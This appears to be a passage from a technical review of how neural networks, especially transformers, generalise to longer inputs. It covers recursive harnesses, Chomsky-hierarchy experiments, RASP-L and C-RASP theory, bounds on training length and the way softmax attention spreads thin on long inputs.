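The headline improvement of 26.9 per cent is a gain of 12.4 points, from 46.1 to 58.5. It came mainly from about 8,000 solutions to synthetic tasks, most of which showed the main model how to divide up a problem. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed those tasks after studying separate examples from each benchmark and working out how to solve them. The result therefore shows that a model can take a way of dividing up a problem and apply it to new content, but not that it can find one for an unfamiliar kind of problem. The harness also needs a capable model. The older 30-billion-weight model averaged 22.6 without a harness and only 15.3 in an RLM before training.

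In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested composition directly with random chains of four tasks, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. They drew the tasks from 87 that the best model in the table solved 97.5 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, the model would complete about 90 per cent of the chains. It completed 55.2 per cent when it worked through all four tasks in one growing prompt. After they trained it to solve one task and pass the rest to a new copy of the harness with an empty prompt, it completed 77.5 per cent. When the prompt suggested this method but the model had not been trained to use it, it completed only 47.2 per cent.

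### Where the gradient stops

These systems divide the work between the network and ordinary code in very different ways.

| System | What the network does | What ordinary code does | Training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba and Sutskever's LSTM | The whole calculation | Nothing | Final answers |
| Neural Programmer-Interpreter | Chooses each call and when to stop | Keeps the stack, moves pointers, writes symbols | Every call |
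| Nye and colleagues' scratchpad | Writes every step and the answer | Nothing | Every written step |
| Meyerson and colleagues' Hanoi system | Makes one move at a time | Orders the calls and counts votes | None |
| Zhang and colleagues' RLM | Writes code and answers questions about pieces | Stores the input and runs the code | Rewards or worked solutions |

Only the LSTM in the first row had to find its own intermediate steps by gradient descent from final answers. Writing a symbol is a discrete choice, so no gradient can pass from the final answer back through the text to the steps that produced it. Nye and colleagues could still train every weight by gradient descent because their training data included the correct symbol at each position. Each step then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, but this method requires someone to know the steps already.

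When nobody can supply the intermediate steps, a model can learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. But a reward for the final answer doesn't identify which steps were right, as Mou and colleagues found with their symbolic executor.

Macfarlane and colleagues kept a gradient running through every step of their interpreter by making its choices nearly but not fully discrete. Steps written as ordinary text use exact symbols, but the gradient can't pass through them. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that rounding to exact symbols helps correct errors, and that designers should weigh losing that correction against the possible benefits of letting language models reason in vectors.

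## Why does transfer to longer inputs succeed on some tasks and fail on others?

The best Neural Turing Machines in Faria and Candido Junior's experiments worked on inputs three times as long as any in training, while some transformers trained on 10-digit sums failed at 11 digits. All of these networks fitted their training examples. Different rules can fit the same short examples but give different answers on long inputs, so the outcome depends on which rule the network's design and training favour. For transformers, the best predictor so far is whether a short program, written in operations that suit a transformer, solves the task at every length. This test is right in most known cases, but it doesn't predict how long the training examples have to be.

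### Two rules that agree up to length 20

Suppose a network has to apply the parity rule, which outputs 1 if a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A capped rule outputs 1 only if the number of ones is odd and at most 19. The two rules agree on all 2,097,150 strings of 1 to 20 bits.

| Length | Share of strings on which the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | None |
| 21 | 1 in 2,097,152 |
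| 25 | About 1 in 2,600 |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 50% |

More training examples of up to 20 bits can't help, because even the complete set fits both rules. A random test at 25 bits probably wouldn't reveal the difference either. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. Choosing one requires an *inductive bias*, a preference independent of the data, which in a neural network comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training method.

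### What Turing-completeness leaves open

In 1994, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks are *Turing-complete*, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation. Delétang and colleagues explain that such results assume unlimited steps and numerical precision. With such precision, a network could store a Turing machine's whole tape in the digits of one number, but a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven decimal digits. Later analyses found that, under more realistic limits, plain recurrent networks can do only what a machine with a fixed number of states can, while LSTMs can also count.

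Unlimited precision would not guarantee transfer to longer inputs. A network that can compute anything can compute both the capped rule and the parity rule, and both have zero error on the short strings. Gradient descent also explores only a small part of the possible weights.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to find out which procedures networks learn in practice. They grouped the tasks by the *Chomsky hierarchy*, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them.

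| Level | Memory needed | Example | How the memory helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Is the number of ones odd? | One state means odd, the other even |
| Context-free | A stack, with only the top item in reach | Reverse a string | Push every symbol, then pop them all |
| Context-sensitive | A tape limited by the input's length | Write a string twice | Go back to the start and read again |
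| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | Recognise programs that eventually stop | Run the program for as long as it takes |

No experiment can fully test the top level, because a program that is still running might stop later.

The researchers compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer, and recurrent networks with a stack or a tape. The stack and tape use soft selection to blend actions such as "push", "pop" and "do nothing". Training inputs had up to 40 symbols and test inputs had 41 to 500. The scores below are the percentage of correct output symbols for the best of ten random starts. Guessing scores 20 per cent on bracketed arithmetic and sorting, and 50 per cent on the other tasks.

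| Task | Level | Plain recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 61% |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 41% | 96% | 95% | 33% | 59% |
| Write a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50% | 53% | 100% | 53% | 58% |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50% | 53% | 100% | 54% | 56% |
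| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50% | 53% | 59% | 52% | 53% |
| Sort symbols from a small alphabet | Context-sensitive | 28% | 78% | 71% | 92% | 99% |

For the recurrent designs, the hierarchy predicts most of the results. The plain network succeeds on the regular task, adding a stack lets it solve the context-free tasks too, and adding a tape lets it solve still more. The trained networks also seem to use their memory as the theory suggests. On arithmetic with brackets, the stack network pushed its current result when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed. Designs that lacked the right memory still failed when given more training data.

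The Chomsky hierarchy doesn't predict the results for transformers, which solved a context-sensitive task but not parity, a task at the lowest level. It also doesn't predict that LSTMs can learn to sort. A network can sort symbols from a small alphabet by counting how often each one occurs, so it doesn't need a tape. Even the tape network failed at binary multiplication, because the task requires more steps than that design takes.

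Delétang and colleagues suggest that transformers fail because longer inputs contain positions that didn't occur in training. They found that the first layer's activity was very different on strings of length 150 than on strings of length 40. That may explain the failure to reverse strings, but it can't fully explain the failure on parity, which doesn't depend on the order of the symbols. One of the five position schemes they tried used no position information, and it did no better.

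### Programs that suit a transformer

A ranking designed for transformers should do better. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) based theirs on RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can change each item in a sequence separately. It can also work like attention, where each position selects earlier positions that meet some condition and takes the average, smallest or largest of their values. RASP-L doesn't allow loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

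"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that fails on long inputs.

Copying shows how the conjecture separates tasks that look alike. Suppose the network has to copy "a c d b" and has written "a c" so far. It can find the "c" in the input, see that "d" follows it, and write "d". A short program can do this at any length if no symbol repeats. In "a b a a b", however, "a" is followed by "b" in two places and by "a" in another, so the network has to keep track of its exact place in the string.

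| Task | Short program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained to length 60, nearly perfect at 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained to length 10, median of 50% at 60 |
| Copy without repeated symbols | Yes | Trained to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | Trained to length 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy strings made of two symbols | None found | Failed on longer strings |
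| Addition | None found | No better than chance five symbols beyond training |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance five symbols beyond training |

A theory devised to explain known results can easily fit them, so stronger evidence comes from changes that Zhou and colleagues made because the conjecture predicted their effects. They had the network write the running parity after each 1 in the input, so that each new symbol required only one short step. Every run trained on up to 40 bits then had perfect accuracy on 50 bits. They also made the task of finding the most frequent symbol harder by having the network write steps that look natural to a person but need a longer RASP-L program. Accuracy on longer inputs fell, even when only the final answer was scored.

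They tested addition on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, using index hints to mark matching digits. When the transformer wrote the lowest digit first, most runs trained on more than 40 digits had perfect accuracy. When it wrote the highest digit first, which takes a much longer program, it did not generalise at all. Training on an even mix of carry lengths fixed this, which supports the part of the conjecture about varied data. Similarly, a network trained to count did not generalise to longer sequences when all its training examples had the same length.

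Another experiment shows the inductive bias directly. A transformer had to decide whether 20 bits were all ones. In training, the last five bits were always ones, so a rule that ignored them would have made no errors. The test inputs had zeros among the last five bits, and the transformer got every case right. In RASP-L, checking for a zero anywhere takes one line, and ignoring five positions would take more. A competing theory, which measures simplicity by polynomial degree, predicts that the network would ignore those bits.

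Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and that the conjecture can't predict how far beyond the training range a network will succeed. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer starts with random weights that mix many computations together. The conjecture covers only a single pass through the layers, but Fan and colleagues extended it to looped transformers by allowing a program to repeat one short RASP-L step. Copying, parity and addition all have such programs.

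### A guarantee without a length

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. They used C-RASP, a precisely defined language whose programs count and compare. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, for example, a program counts both and compares the totals. To detect "ab", another program counts every "b" that directly follows an "a", then checks whether the count is at least one.

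The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer with nearly the lowest complexity among those that are correct on every input of up to n/2 symbols. Complexity depends on such things as the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for all sufficiently large n, the transformer the learner picks is correct on every input of up to n symbols.

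The proof uses the fact that one program works at every length, so the learner never needs a transformer above a certain complexity. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple. Each incorrect one gives a wrong answer at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

Parity has no C-RASP program, but the capped rule does, because a program can check whether the count equals 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. A learner restricted to C-RASP programs could therefore fit parity up to any given length, but it would need larger programs for longer strings and so would never settle on a single one.

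Huang and colleagues proved that no transformer covered by the theorem can copy arbitrary strings or do addition at every length. If the input has two halves of N symbols each, the second half can use at most a fixed multiple of log N bits of information from the first. For halves of 1,000 bits, that limit is the same multiple of about ten, but copying the first half requires all 1,000 bits.

The theory did well in experiments with 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised on all 13 languages with programs and none of the other four. In one of the failed tasks, the network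 only has to remember whether the last symbol other than "e" was a "b". This task is at the easiest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, and LSTMs handle it well.

One weakness of the experiments is that the researchers chose the training settings partly based on performance on inputs of up to 100 symbols, twice the training length. The results therefore show what a well-tuned transformer can do, but someone with only short examples could not have tuned it this way.

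The theorem does not specify the length at which success begins. It also assumes that the model fits every short input perfectly, and it covers only transformers with ordinary position numbers or none. A later version, C*-RASP, extends the guarantee to vocabularies that grow with the input, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). This version also relies on an idealised learner.

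### Why no formula can give the length

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no computable formula can give, for C-RASP in general, how long the training strings must be to tell apart any two different programs of up to a given size. Their learner is more powerful than any real one because it sees every string up to the maximum training length and can check every program against all of them.

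The proof links this question to equations with whole-number solutions. A C-RASP program can check a multiplication by counting blocks of letters. To represent 3 × 2 = 6, for example, the string is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters are markers that help the program check that every block has the same length. Yang and colleagues combined such checks to build, for any equation of this kind, a program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution.

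If a formula gave a sufficient training length, a computer could test all strings up to that length. If the program accepted none of them, it would be equivalent to a program that accepts nothing, so the equation would have no solution. This test would decide whether any such equation has a solution, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that. The required length must therefore grow faster than any computable function of program size.

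The result applies to transformers with two or more layers that don't round numbers inside attention. It describes the worst case among all programs of a given size, so it doesn't mean that every task is hard. For instance, short strings are enough to learn the majority rule if the learner knows that the program needs only one level of counting. Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for very long strings is one reason trained transformers eventually fail on long inputs, but a worst-case result can't show that this causes failure on any particular task.

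Rounding inside attention makes the bound computable. A transformer with fixed precision can count only up to some limit, so a training length exponential in the transformer's size is sufficient. Yang and colleagues also proved that this exponential growth is unavoidable. For example, a program that accepts only the string of one million a's needs 20 bits to store that number, but on every shorter string it gives the same output as a program that accepts nothing.

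### A prediction that failed

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that parity with a cap has a C-RASP program, so in theory transformers should generalise on it. But in experiments, transformers fail even when the cap is only about 50.

Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the size of the program. To check whether a count is even and below a cap, the program lists every allowed value, so its length grows in proportion to the cap. By contrast, "more than 50 a's" needs only the number 50, which takes six bits. They proved that fixed-precision transformers and C-RASP programs with one level of counting never need more than exponentially many examples, relative to the program's size. They improved on the previous doubly exponential bound by showing that any two different programs disagree on some string with a short description,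 such as "a million a's followed by b".

On this account, as the cap rises, the number of examples needed may grow exponentially for parity but only polynomially for "more than k a's". This fits the experiments, in which transformers generalised almost perfectly on the second task. However, the bound only gives a number of examples that is enough, and fewer might also work. Capped parity might be hard for some other reason, such as the difficulty of finding the program by gradient descent.

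### A few long examples or many short ones

Longer training inputs can partly make up for fewer examples, and vice versa. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) worked out this trade-off for transformers with fixed precision and no position information, using two idealised learners. One picks any transformer that fits all the training data, and the other draws weights at random until the resulting transformer fits.

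They first proved that if two such transformers agree on every string up to some length C, they agree on all strings. One of the two formulas they give for C is

C = (rL + s)! / ((rL)! · s!)

where L is the number of layers in the learner's network, s is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and r depends on the numerical precision. The other formula is sometimes smaller, and the lower value applies.

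The proof compares two transformers using a machine that reads a string and checks whether the transformers have disagreed yet. Once the machine leaves a state, it can never return to it. For example, suppose one transformer detects "an a, later a b" and the other detects "an a, later a b, later another a". The machine changes state at the first a and again at the next b, where the transformers' outputs differ. The machine can change state at most C times, so if two transformers disagree on a longer string, they also disagree on some string of length C or less.

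Random training strings may not trigger all the moves. With N strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on longer strings is at most

error ≤ M / (N · a(K))

where M depends mainly on the sizes of the networks. The term a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s. With two symbols and C = 10, the formula gives these relative costs:

| Training length K | a(K) | Relative number of examples | Relative number of symbols |
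|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again saves little. Below length 10, the formula gives no guarantee, however many examples are used. Henry and colleagues also proved that for some tasks the error follows this pattern up to a constant factor.

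Their experiments used ordinary gradient descent on three kinds of task, such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. When the networks were tested on strings five times as long as those in training, training on a few long examples had often worked better than training on many short ones with the same total number of symbols. Tasks that needed a larger transformer also needed longer examples and more of them, but the size of the network being trained mattered little. This agrees with an earlier addition study that Yang and colleagues describe, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights all failed at 20 digits after training on 15, but training on 30 digits could give success at 60.

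Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas can't yet give a realistic length for a particular network. The second formula for C includes the number of values a stored number can take, raised to at least the second power. For 32-bit numbers, this term exceeds 10¹⁹. The theory also excludes the majority rule, because a fixed-precision transformer can't compare two counts that grow without limit.

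### Attention spreads thin

Even a transformer that has found the right procedure can lose it on long inputs, because softmax gives every item some weight. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the largest weight any of n items can receive is at most

(1/n) · exp(δ/θ)

where δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and θ is the temperature. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the weights of the network put a limit on δ. As n grows, every item's share must therefore shrink towards zero.

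The speed depends on the gap δ. In Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the average gap across the attention heads was 5.7 on a sample of computer code, and the largest was 14.8. At a temperature of 1, a head with the average gap can give at most 3 per cent of its weight to any one of 10,000 items. The head with the largest gap could in principle stay sharp until there were millions of items.

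A small network with one attention head was trained to find the largest of up to 16 items and report one of that item's features.

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

Lowering the temperature when attention looked too spread out raised accuracy only slightly, to 57.7 per cent at 1,024 items and 14.0 per cent at 16,384. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the item with the highest score, but when there are many items, that is often the wrong one. The Differentiable Neural Computer had a similar problem when researchers enlarged its memory.

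Huang and colleagues avoid this effect by multiplying every attention score by the logarithm of the input length, n. An item whose score is 2 higher than all the others then has n² times the weight of each other item, so it outweighs them combined at any length. Standard transformers don't include this multiplication, so the theorem can guarantee success at every length on tasks where they must eventually fail. Majority is less affected because it depends on an average over the whole input rather than on picking out one item.

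### Where the theories go wrong

The table lists cases that at least one theory gets wrong or doesn't cover.

| Case | Result | Problem for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on parity | Fails | The Chomsky hierarchy puts parity at its easiest level |
| LSTM sorting a small alphabet | 99% | The hierarchy calls for a tape |
| Transformer on parity with a cap of 50 | Fails | C-RASP predicts success, but not how much training it takes |
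| Largest of 16,384 items after training on 16 | 12% | RASP-L has "largest" as a basic operation |
| Addition with coupled positions | Over 95% at 200 digits | C-RASP theory covers only ordinary position numbers or none |
| Looped transformer on parity | Almost no errors at twice the training length | RASP-L and C-RASP describe a single pass |

The last two successes are consistent with the theories because the designers changed what the transformer has to compute. Coupled positions remove the need for arithmetic on positions, and loops and written steps let the transformer run one short program repeatedly. The theories are most useful here as a guide to what a designer should supply.

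The existence of a short program is a fact about the task, so it can't explain why networks with the same design and the same kind of data differ in how well they handle longer inputs. When Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to write the running parity of strings of up to 30 bits, some runs were perfect at 50 bits and others were not.
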